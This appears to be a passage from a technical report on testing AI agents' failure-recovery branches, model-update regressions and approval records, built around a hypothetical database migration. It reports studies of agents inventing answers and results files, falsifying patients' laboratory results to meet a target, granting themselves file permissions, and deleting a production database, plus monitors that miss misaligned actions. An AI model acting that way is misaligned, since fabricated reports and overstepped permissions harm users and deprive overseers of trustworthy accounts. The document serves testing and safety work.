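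When agents invented answers, they mostly did so without retrying. Among runs with a persistent, visible error, 20.7% of those with at most one retry ended in fabrication, compared with 7.0% of those with three or more. When data was truncated or malformed, agents usually accepted it the first time they saw it, and they repeated the faulty call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with simulated tools. Each fault is either a visible error or plausible-looking wrong data. It is also either temporary, so a second call works, or permanent, so the agent must find another tool or stop. The researchers ran each model both with a standard prompt and with one that warned it about tool failures. The table gives success rates for three of the nine models.

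| Model and prompt | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong data | Permanent wrong data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, standard | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, warned | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76% | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
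| MiniMax-M2.7, standard | 57% | 37% | 23% | 10% | 7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | 56% | 44% | 25% | 9% | 9% |

Without the warning, all three models failed at least 90% of the tasks with wrong data, although a second call would have corrected the temporary faults. The warning raised Gemini's success on these tasks from about 8% to 39% and did little harm to its work on tasks without faults, but it did almost nothing for MiniMax. Gemini may therefore have been able to recognise much of the wrong data but did not check for it unless told to. Given this improvement, Zhu and colleagues seem too pessimistic about prompting when they conclude that neither it nor larger models solve the problem.

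### What the agent could have known

A high failure rate in these tests can have different causes. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that the same fault and outcome can mean different things, depending on whether the agent had seen evidence of the truth.

In one test, an agent tries to change an airline reservation. The tool reports success, but the test harness has blocked the change, which the agent could discover by reading the reservation again. An agent that tells the customer the flight has changed may have read the unchanged reservation and disregarded it, or it may never have run the check it needed.

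He and colleagues examined 1,191 runs covering four kinds of fault. In their main analysis of the blocked change, 101 of 141 runs ended with the agent relying on the false report. In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had seen the true record before it first used the false information. In the other 84 it had not, so it was not ignoring the evidence when it did so. It saw the record later in 27 of these runs and never saw it in 57.

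The models differed greatly in how often they checked:

| Model | Runs | Saw the true record before using the report | Saw it only afterwards | Never saw it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false report in all 30 runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only one of 29. But DeepSeek never read the record, so the test doesn't show whether it would have believed the record over the report. It may just need an instruction to look. Agents relied on the false report in 76 of 115 runs with a cue to read the reservation back, and in all 115 paired runs without the cue.

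He and colleagues also distinguish between preventing an error, later withdrawing a false statement, and repairing the damage. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the record late, it no longer endorsed the false report at the end. This kind of correction has limited value in the database move, because if the agent discovers missing records after it has switched customers to the new server, admitting the mistake does not restore them.

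### Choosing the wrong branch

An agent that sees an error still has to decide whether to retry, change its request or stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that this choice depends on where the error message appears in the conversation. The paper tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

When the error was left in the tool's response, five of six models retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was correct. The researchers then used software to add a note describing the failure and recommending an action. In one version, the note replaced the record of the failed call. In another, the same note followed the record as a new user message.

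After an error that no retry could fix, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases without any note and in 100% when the note followed the failed call, but in only 2% when the note replaced the call. Llama 3.1 8B had the same problem. On average across the other models, the two note formats worked almost equally well. A harness developer who chose a format by testing those models could therefore have broken a contingency branch that already worked in Llama.

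Testers also have to define which recoveries are allowed. In most of their runs, Kaynar and colleagues prevented agents from changing file permissions. Without this restriction, the share of DeepSeek-V4's answers that were correct after a permission error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The researchers counted this as recovery, which it was in their test environment. But in the database move, an agent that gives itself access to a locked file has skipped the approved branch, which was to stop and page the engineer. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also been trying to get past an access problem.

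### Carrying out the right branch badly

Even when a retry is the right choice, it can repeat an action the server has already carried out. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* measures this with three actions on a controlled database: adding an alert, updating a support ticket and moving a case between states. The experiment replayed recorded responses from two models, listed as GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so the results describe the software around the models and do not compare the models.

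Three simple versions of this software each repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request. The full version repeated no actions. It attached an idempotency key to each action and logged it before sending it.

After a crash, the full version checked the database to see whether the action had taken effect, a step called reconciliation. With reconciliation turned off, there were still no repeated actions, but the outcome was unknown in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action. An agent that doesn't know the outcome cannot safely continue or undo its work.

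In another experiment with lost or delayed replies, the simple versions repeated every alert and ticket update but never the change of state. The database accepted that change only if the case was still in its old state, so it rejected the second request. A company can protect a step such as the switch to the new server in the same way.

The safeguards slowed the system, and the full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also marked an action as complete only if evidence was stored, so when writing that evidence failed, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The study is a single-author preprint that used only 24 constructed cases, so the contrast between the versions is more informative than the exact rates.

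### Three tests for the database move

The company can test each kind of failure separately. The harness injects the faults while the agent moves a test database:

| Failure | Test | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing the trigger | The copy tool reports success but leaves out the last 10% of the rows | The agent compares the two databases and finds the gap before it switches customers |
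| Choosing the wrong branch | The harness presents a clear error: a timeout with proof that the write did not happen, a damaged copy, or a refusal of access | The agent retries the write, restores the snapshot, or stops and pages the engineer, respectively |
| Carrying out the right branch badly | The harness tells the agent to restore a snapshot, offers a newer but incomplete one alongside the right one, and interrupts the restore halfway | The database contains every original record exactly once |

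To account for He and colleagues' objection, the company should run two versions of the first test. In one, the copy tool's response includes the row counts. In the other, the agent has to request them. If the agent fails only the second version, an instruction to request the counts may be enough. If no tool can provide the counts, the agent cannot pass until the company adds one.

The company should grade all three tests by examining the database and the log of tool calls. Having another model judge the agent's final message is a poor substitute. When Gurram had three language models judge the answers against the benchmark's brief task descriptions, the injected mistake seemed to raise the error rate by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 22 points when a program checked the actual calls and values.

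Separate tests also show which repair is worth making first. Suppose the agent faces 100 damaged copies. It detects 60, chooses to restore in 54 of those cases, and restores the data correctly in 51. The overall success rate is

0.60 × 0.90 × 0.944 = 0.51

A perfect restore script would raise the success rate only to 54%. If the harness compared the databases itself and always reported any damage to the agent, the rate would rise to about 85%, provided the agent handled the other 40 cases as well as the first 60. Those 40 may be harder, so the company should measure the rate again after the change.

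### Comparing the remedies

The studies in this table tested several ways to improve recovery. They used different tasks and models, so effect sizes are not directly comparable across rows.

| Remedy | Models | Measured improvement | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic retries outside the model (Mazumder and Lia) | Llama 3.3 70B | Passes after a timeout rose from 3 to 10 of 10 | Passes with stale data went from 4 to 3 of 10 |
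| Software that adds notes to errors (Woo and colleagues) | Open models, 7–8 billion and 32–70 billion parameters | Success on ToolMaze's visible errors rose by 14.2 and 10.5 points | No measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, another benchmark |
| Idempotency keys, a log and reconciliation (*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*) | Recorded responses from two models | Repeated actions fell from 117 to 0 of 200 | Far fewer actions per second |
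| Instruction never to fabricate (Kaynar and colleagues) | The four models in their study | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% | With truncated data it went from 38% to 40% |
| Monitor that checks the agent's answers (Kaynar and colleagues) | The same four, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor | Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell to 10.8% | Fabrication with truncated data was still 32.1% |

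Fixed handlers work well when a program can recognise the fault and one response is always right, but their measured effect depends on how the test defines the fault. In Mazumder and Lia's test, retries fixed all ten permission errors, probably because their software altered only one response and the second request went through, whereas a real refusal would usually persist.

Handlers also need accurate information about the error. The software built by Woo and colleagues gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors and no advice for most of the rest. A version that was given the exact type of each fault did better by another 17 to 19 points. The harness that runs a tool can often identify the fault type, so it should pass this on to the model. It should also indicate whether a retry is safe, because retrying, the researchers' standard advice for temporary errors, could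 duplicate a payment or a database write.

In a small trial with a coding agent, the software made honest reporting of failures more common. When a data service refused access, agents running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B reported the problem in all 12 runs with the software. Without it, agents reported the problem in 67% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. In the rest, they wrote a results file whose contents they must have invented.

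A final check is unreliable if the information it compares is incomplete or wrong. The monitor used by Kaynar and colleagues looked for the answer's numbers in the tools' responses and recalculated totals. If a tool had returned only half the rows, the agent's total matched those rows and passed. The monitor also started only after an error message, so it never acted in 224 of 324 runs with truncated data. For the database move, a program should compare the new database directly with the original, so that the check doesn't depend on anything the agent received.

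A check can also look useful just because it stops a lot of work. Gurram tested a rule-based monitor that withheld suspicious answers and found that it did no better than withholding the same number at random. A company should therefore record how many good actions a check interrupts as well as how many bad ones it catches.

Recovery training could help where no one can write a reliable rule, for example when the agent must judge whether an unfamiliar warning matters. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but those results do not show how much a language-model agent would gain. The company can find out by collecting engineers' corrections from its own failed tests, training the agent on some of them and testing it on faults it has not seen. Until then, the company has better evidence for putting the row comparison, retry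 limit and idempotency keys in the harness, where they work the same way with any model.

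## Retesting rare branches when the model changes

Even with fixed checks in the harness, the agent's model has to choose whether to retry, restore or stop. When that model changes, earlier test results may no longer describe how the agent chooses.

New training can make a model more likely to keep working on a task instead of stopping for help. An engineer who shortens the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) may delete the line about counting rows. The provider may change the software that runs the model, or put a different model behind the same name. Average scores mostly reflect common tasks, so they can rise after any of these changes even if a rarely used branch has broken.

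### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the company has 300 branch tests and the old version passes 288. The new version has six negative flips (2% of the tests) and six positive flips, so it also passes 288. If all six negative flips are among the ten tests of the restore branch, the new version fails most of that branch's tests even though the total is unchanged.

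*CASPER* (2026) describes an argument for reporting results by "slices", or groups of similar cases. For the database move, each branch could be a slice.

A team can also compare versions without deciding in advance which answers are right. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two versions choose different types of outcome for the same request. The company could test both versions on the same faults and have an engineer inspect every case where one retries and the other stops. This comparison would miss a case where both versions restore the database but the new one picks the wrong snapshot.

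### ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 did not follow that instruction, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

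The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. On a test of only primes, this change looked like a collapse in ability.

Chen and colleagues' revised study includes 500 composite numbers, but it still doesn't show whether GPT-4 could identify primes in March. They drew the composites at random from a range in which about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or 5. Calling those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The critique had left out composites with small factors to rule out such shortcuts.

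The critique also objected to the study's measure of code quality, which counted correct code as a failure if the model added explanatory text around it. It argued that the study showed a change only in the models' behaviour, meaning what they do with a given prompt, and not in their capabilities. James Zou, one of the study's researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

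A change in the model's behaviour can be enough to make a contingency branch fail. If the harness accepts only a bare command and the new model adds a friendly sentence, the restore may never start. The difference between changed behaviour and lost capability matters more for the repair, since a different prompt may fix the problem if the model still has the capability. The prime number test also shows why branch tests need cases where the branch should not run. If every test involves a damaged copy, an agent that restores the database every time will pass them all.

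### Training new models to be compatible

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, measured negative flips when a newer base model replaced an older one, with both versions trained for the same task. The table shows three updates on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Positive flips can be calculated by adding the negative flips to the change in accuracy.

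| Update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | 72.74% | 72.91% | 10.27% | 10.44% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | 69.76% | 78.02% | 3.09% | 11.35% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | 32.38% | 69.76% | 2.47% | 39.85% |

The Llama update hardly changed the average, yet more than one question in ten went from right to wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues generally found more of these negative flips when the gain in accuracy was smaller, so a minor update isn't necessarily safe.

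A small add-on to the new model, called a compatibility adapter, cut negative flips in the Llama update by about 40%, to 6.10%, and raised accuracy to 79.53%. During training, the adapter learned to imitate the new model wherever the adapter's own prediction was correct, and the old model wherever that prediction was wrong.

The method worked less well when the old model was much weaker. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, the method lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 30% to 27% and barely reduced negative flips. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a model through a provider's interface usually doesn't have.

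A company might instead try to predict which requests the new model will get wrong and send those to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on six updates of small open models and found that no single warning signal worked best across tasks and updates. On one multiple-choice benchmark, they used the new model's confidence to identify negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Among questions the old model had answered correctly, this method ranked a negative flip as riskier than another question 82% to 85% of the time. But a company often doesn't know which questions the old model answered correctly, and without that information the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is guessing.

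Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three examples they discuss, by 1.8 percentage points. Sending a request back repairs some negative flips, but it also discards answers that only the new model gets right. The company therefore can't rely on such signals to decide which branch tests to skip.

### Agents and safety behaviour in 2025 and 2026

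*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) put agents in situations where they could reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The agent should have reported the shortfall, but MiniMax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients.

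In a 2026 revision, the researchers compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions. The share of runs with a deliberate violation rose in four pairs and fell in five. Only two changes in this rate were large enough to rule out chance, and both were for the worse:

| Model | Violations, older version | Violations, newer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
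| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |

Language models graded the runs, and nobody checked the grades by hand. But both versions in each pair were tested on the same scenarios and graded by the same models, so the comparison between versions is more reliable than the exact rates.

An overall rate can hide opposite changes in its parts. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that attacks meant to get harmful answers from GPT models succeeded 8% more often in the newer generation. Multimodal attacks, which use more than text, succeeded 18% more often, while text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often. The overall success rate rose by 10% for Claude models and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen.

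A comparison that skips model versions can also miss problems. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examined the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write secure code. In three model families, the gap was narrower in the newest version than in the first but had widened in between, at least when each model had 50 attempts at a task. A company that adopted the middle version would have had a worse result than the overall trend suggests.

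Error handling can also change. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from some newer Claude models raised different types of exception. A handler written for the old type would not catch the new one. Teams can also cause regressions by merging models. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that merging a coding model with a general-purpose one worsened aspects of its code, such as logical correctness, by up to 18%.

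### Faults in the serving software

A model's behaviour can change even if nobody retrains it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware setup that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

One fault, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got many poor answers while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

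The last fault resembled the latent defects in ordinary software. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and then picking one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the calculation, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The bug appeared only under certain conditions, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

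Anthropic's tests and its trial release to small groups of users did not catch the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers independently of each other, 300 single-request tests will include two or three affected requests on average, with a 9% chance of including none. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. A customer can do the same on a small scale by repeating a few branch tests every day, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

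### How many tests a comparison needs

Suppose the restore branch worked 99% of the time with the old model, and the company wants to know whether this has fallen to 95%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If each version gets its own random set of cases, the usual formula gives the number of runs for each version:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.97 × 0.03) + 0.84 × √(0.99 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05)]² / 0.04² ≈ 285

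The 0.97 is the average of the two success rates, and the 0.04 is the difference between them.

Running both versions on the same cases is usually more efficient. A hard case is often hard for both versions, and testing them on the same cases keeps this shared difficulty from adding noise to the comparison. The measured difference then comes only from cases that one version passes and the other fails.

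| Fall in success rate | Separate cases | Same cases | Assumed flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% to 95% | 285 for each version | About 200 | 4% newly fail, none newly pass |
| 75% to 71% | About 1,930 for each version | About 390 | 6% newly fail, 2% newly pass |

The saving depends on how closely the two versions' results match. In the first example, if their failures are unrelated, about 5% of cases newly fail and 1% newly pass, and the paired comparison also needs about 285 cases. It still shows which cases broke.

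Some flips happen by chance. *Chronicle* (2026) notes that a language model's output isn't exactly repeatable even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. If an agent has a random 2% chance of failing each of the company's 300 tests, and the tests are run twice without any change, an average of about six tests will newly fail on the second run and about six will newly pass. *Test Before You Deploy* reports a function that passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, and suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. Random variation could also explain a single failure.

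The company should therefore rerun each newly failing test, perhaps ten times on each version. If the true failure rate is still 2%, the chance of three or more failures in ten is less than one in 1,000. Repeated runs can confirm a flip, but they don't replace testing different cases. Li and colleagues saw no violations in 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.7, but they based their 8.8% upper bound on the violation rate on the 40 scenarios, because two versions of one scenario are too similar to count separately.

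A small set of tests can still detect a high failure rate. If the new model fails half of all restores, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five different cases will fail, but if it fails 5%, there is a 60% chance that ten cases will all pass. The company could run the small set after every change and save the 200 paired cases for a new model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear even in thousands of tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of such failures from how close the model comes to failing in tests it passes.

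A model given the same input repeatedly may fail once in 1,000 attempts, so a single run will almost certainly look fine. Jones and colleagues call this chance, p, the elicitation probability of the input. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of inputs from those expected in use.
2. Estimate p for each input, by running it many times or by reading the model's own probabilities for its next words.
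3. Take the ten inputs with the highest p and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare the inputs are, then extend it to rarer inputs.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. For example, a vendor of database agents might test 1,000 damaged copies and estimate how likely its agent is to continue instead of restoring. Imagine that the most dangerous copy in 100 has a p of 0.1%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Extending this pattern gives the last two rows:

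| Most dangerous copy in | −ln p | Chance that the agent continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

If the other copies follow the same pattern, a vendor that runs each of the 1,000 once has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures, even though a large deployment would include copies on which the agent fails quite often.

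Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of these tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The forecasts are therefore useful for deciding which branches need more work, but too rough for certifying a failure rate.

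They also assume that future inputs will resemble the sample, and the researchers did not test what happens when the inputs differ. After a model change, the vendor would also have to estimate the probabilities again.

Estimating a p of 0.1% takes thousands of runs for each input, and many commercial models don't expose the probabilities that would make these runs unnecessary. The vendor can shorten each run by replaying only the step where the agent chooses a branch, not the whole database move.

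### Options for handling an update, and their costs

The company can limit how often the model changes or how much each change matters. To compare costs, suppose each branch test costs $4 in model fees and server time. Running 200 cases on both versions then costs $1,600 for one branch and $4,800 for all three.

| Option | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pin a version, so that the agent keeps using the same model | The company goes without improvements and must eventually move | Changes in serving software, tools and data |
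| Run the old and new versions side by side | Fees for two models and staff time to compare them | Branches that ordinary work doesn't trigger |
| Retest only the affected branches | Staff time to work out what a change could affect, plus $1,600 per branch | Side effects on other branches |
| Put the branch in fixed code | Engineers' time to write and maintain it | Situations the programmer did not foresee |

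Pinning a model by name works only if the name always refers to the same model. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced the model behind that name with a version less prone to repeating itself. A customer with that name in its settings received a different model without changing anything. A company that pins a model by name should therefore record the date of each test along with the name.

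A pinned version also lasts only as long as the provider offers it. In 2023, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised OpenAI for keeping its fixed versions available for only a few months. If a provider gives 60 days' notice and a full retest takes six weeks, the company has less than three weeks to repair whatever it finds. Users of Claude Fable 5 had no such period when Anthropic suspended it in June 2026. Testing a second model in advance costs more, but the company can then switch to it if the first becomes unavailable.

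A new version can run alongside the old one in two ways. In a shadow release, it receives real requests but its actions have no effect. In a canary release, it does real work for a small share of users. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends both, with rules for automatically returning to the old version.

Ordinary work rarely reaches these branches. At 200 moves a year, a month in shadow mode covers about 17 moves and, on average, fewer than one timeout. The chance that the month includes a restore is below 2%. The company has to inject faults to learn anything about those branches. A shadow agent also can't see the effects of its own actions, so comparing it with the old agent becomes unreliable once the two choose different steps.

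Retesting only selected branches makes most sense when it is clear which branches a change affects. For example, a new version of the restore tool affects the restore branch but not the pager. A new model, however, can affect every branch in which it makes a decision. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important tests and running all of them whenever the model, prompts or underlying documents change substantially.

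If the company updates its model four times a year, testing the restore decision with 200 paired cases at each update costs $6,400 a year. Moving that decision into code would cost $3,000 and pay for itself by the second update, although the code would still need testing when the database or its tools change.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes similar repairs for coding agents. After one agent wrote a punctuation mark that its prompt had forbidden, the remedy was an automatic check that blocked the mark. Another agent wiped uncommitted notes by running the Git command "git reset --hard", which led to a program that inspects commands before they run. Such a program may still miss a different command with the same effect, so tests for a new model should include attempts to get the forbidden result in other ways.

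## Deciding whether an approved branch can still be relied on

The company with the database agent now has results from rehearsals, injected faults, drills and comparisons between models. Each result holds only for the software, data and staff in place on the day it was obtained, so someone has to decide whether a branch's approval still stands. That decision is easier if the approval states what it depends on and when it expires.

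### The approval record

Suppose the company has grown and its agent now makes 2,000 moves a year. At one restore per 1,000 moves, the agent needs the restore branch about twice a year, which shortens the cheapest interval between rehearsals from three months to one month. The company has rehearsed the restore monthly for two years. Each time, the harness damaged a test database and the agent restored it correctly.

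| Field | Entry for the restore branch |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | A program finds that the copied data does not match the original |
| Permitted actions | The agent may restore the latest snapshot and replay the log of later changes, once. It may not delete snapshots, change permissions or touch other databases |
| Assumptions | The snapshot is complete, less than 24 hours old and stored apart from the live data. The log contains every later change, the login works, and the database is no larger than two terabytes |
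| Versions tested | Database 16, restore script 3.2, harness 5.1, and the model as served on the test dates |
| Results | 24 successes in 24 monthly tests |
| Expiry date | 30 January 2027, which is 60 days after the latest successful test |
| Changes that end approval early | A new version of the database, script or harness, a new model, a new storage location, or a failed restore |
| After approval ends | An engineer must consent to each restore |

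The expiry date is needed because the list of changes covers only events that somebody notices. With monthly rehearsals, a 60-day limit lets the company miss one without the branch's approval expiring. The permitted actions need firm limits because an agent with general permission to "repair the copy" might delete a storage volume, as the PocketOS agent did.

### Checks at the moment of use

The snapshot job could fail the night before a move, weeks before the approval expires, so the harness has to check the assumptions when the move starts and again when the trigger occurs.

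| Assumption | Check | If it is false before the move | If it is false when the agent needs the restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The snapshot is recent and complete | Read its date and count its records | Take a new snapshot | Stop and page the engineer |
| The log contains every later change | Compare its first entry with the time of the snapshot | Restart the log and take a new snapshot | Stop and page the engineer, because a restore would lose newer records |
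| The login works | Log in | Postpone the move and renew the login | Page the engineer, who has her own login |

Most of these problems are easy to fix before the move and hard to fix during it, so the harness should block any move that lacks a usable restore. At GitLab, engineers would have found the backup storage empty if they had checked it before starting the repair.

If a check gives no answer, the harness should treat it as failed. A branch can still fail after its checks pass, because a snapshot with the right number of records may contain wrong values, and a login that works at the start may expire an hour later. The response to a failed check is itself a contingency branch, which the company can test by giving the harness an old snapshot or an expired login.

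### What 24 successes support

After the 24 successes, the 95% upper bound on the restore's failure rate is about 12%. At that rate, a restore needed twice a year would fail about once every four years. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 successes in total, or 25 years of monthly rehearsals.

The number of successes that count depends on how closely the tests resemble the next demand:

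| Situation | Successes that count | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests varied as real demands do, and nothing important has changed | 24 | 12% |
| The company upgraded the database after the 18th test | 6 | 39% |
| Every test used the same data and the same damage, and the script always treats them the same way | Little more than 1 | Up to 95% |

Identical tests can still reveal whether something, such as a password or a snapshot job, has broken since last month, but they provide little evidence about a database unlike the one tested. Suppose all 24 rehearsals had data in both tables, and such cases make up 80% of real demands. The tests don't cover the other 20%, all of which could fail, so the bound on the failure rate for all demands is 0.8 × 12% + 20%, or about 29%. Varying the size of the database, the type of damage and the moment of interruption would make the same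 number of rehearsals more informative.

Component tests can add evidence with little effort. If the company tries the restore login every day for two years and it never fails, the upper bound on the login's chance of failure is about 0.4%. But daily logins can't show whether the restore script sends the data to the wrong place. Analysis covers inputs that nobody thought to test. For example, a symbolic execution tool can establish that no pair of row counts still makes check_copy divide by zero, provided the tool explores every path.

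A Bayesian calculation can combine such evidence with the 24 rehearsals. Suppose the component tests, the analysis and the history of similar scripts lead the engineers to expect a 5% failure rate, which they express as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. Each success adds one to the second parameter, so after 24 successes it is 43. The failure rate then has a 95% probability of being below 1 − 0.05^(1/43), or 6.7%. The improvement over 12% comes almost entirely from the engineers' judgement, so the record should list that judgement and the reasons for it separately from the test count.

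### Four possible decisions

The company can renew an approval, narrow the permitted actions, require a person's consent or withdraw the branch. Different decisions can apply to different uses of the same branch:

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | The assumptions hold, and the branch does less harm than its absence | Restores of databases up to two terabytes |
| Narrow the permitted actions | The evidence covers only some uses | Retries only for requests with an idempotency key |
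| Require consent | A person can check something the harness can't, and waiting does little harm | Restores of larger databases |
| Withdraw | The branch does more harm than its absence | Retries of writes on servers that ignore idempotency keys |

The company should renew the approval and keep improving the branch, even with a bound as high as 12%. At $500,000 per loss and two demands a year, a restore that failed 12% of the time would cost the company about $120,000 a year, while having no restore would cost $1 million.

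The engineer's consent helps only if she has enough information to refuse. She needs to see how old the snapshot is, how many records are involved and what the restore would overwrite. The record also has to specify what the agent does if she doesn't answer, such as stop all writes and page her deputy.

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in an account of safety work on long-running models. A monitor can pause the model's session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. Replaying old cases tests well whether a repair fixed known problems, but it is weaker evidence about new ones.

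A decision to withdraw approval from a branch should include a condition for restoring it. In August 2026, OpenAI kept many jobs involving its Astra models paused until staff had moved them to systems that met stricter security requirements. It also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards in smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. For the database move, the condition for allowing retries again could be that 50 delayed replies produce no duplicate record.

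### When expiry is too strict

Suppose the company instead ends every approval after 30 days, or as soon as anything in the system changes. If a rehearsal is five days late, the agent loses its restore. At a rate of 0.3 breaking changes a year, the chance that the restore is broken rises from 2.4% after 30 days to 2.8% after 35, whereas disabling it guarantees that the agent has no restore.

One change can also end several approvals at once. If each of four server upgrades a year cancels the approval of all three branches and retesting takes a week, the agent has no approved branch for 28 days a year. At the usual rate, it would make about 150 moves in that time, and seven or eight of them would hit a timeout. The agent would then have to stop mid-move or improvise, which the company approved the branches to prevent.

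The company can avoid this by blocking new moves when an approval ends, while leaving the branches available to moves already under way. It can also have each change end approval only for the parts it affects. A new model may choose the wrong moment for a restore, but it doesn't damage the restore script, so an engineer can still run it herself. Approval to stop and page the engineer should never expire automatically, because that branch is the fallback when all the others have lapsed. If the branch's test is overdue, the harness should alert the owner and keep the branch available.

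Leniency is also risky, because if a manager can extend an approval with one click and no new test, the expiry date soon has no effect. The company could allow a single two-week extension and require a name and a reason for it.

### Safety cases in nuclear power and at OpenAI

An approval record covers one branch, whereas a safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, according to *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*. Anthropic, which has published sketches of such arguments for AI, writes that the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Tests alone can rarely establish such a bound, so the argument also has to draw on analysis, component tests and physical limits.

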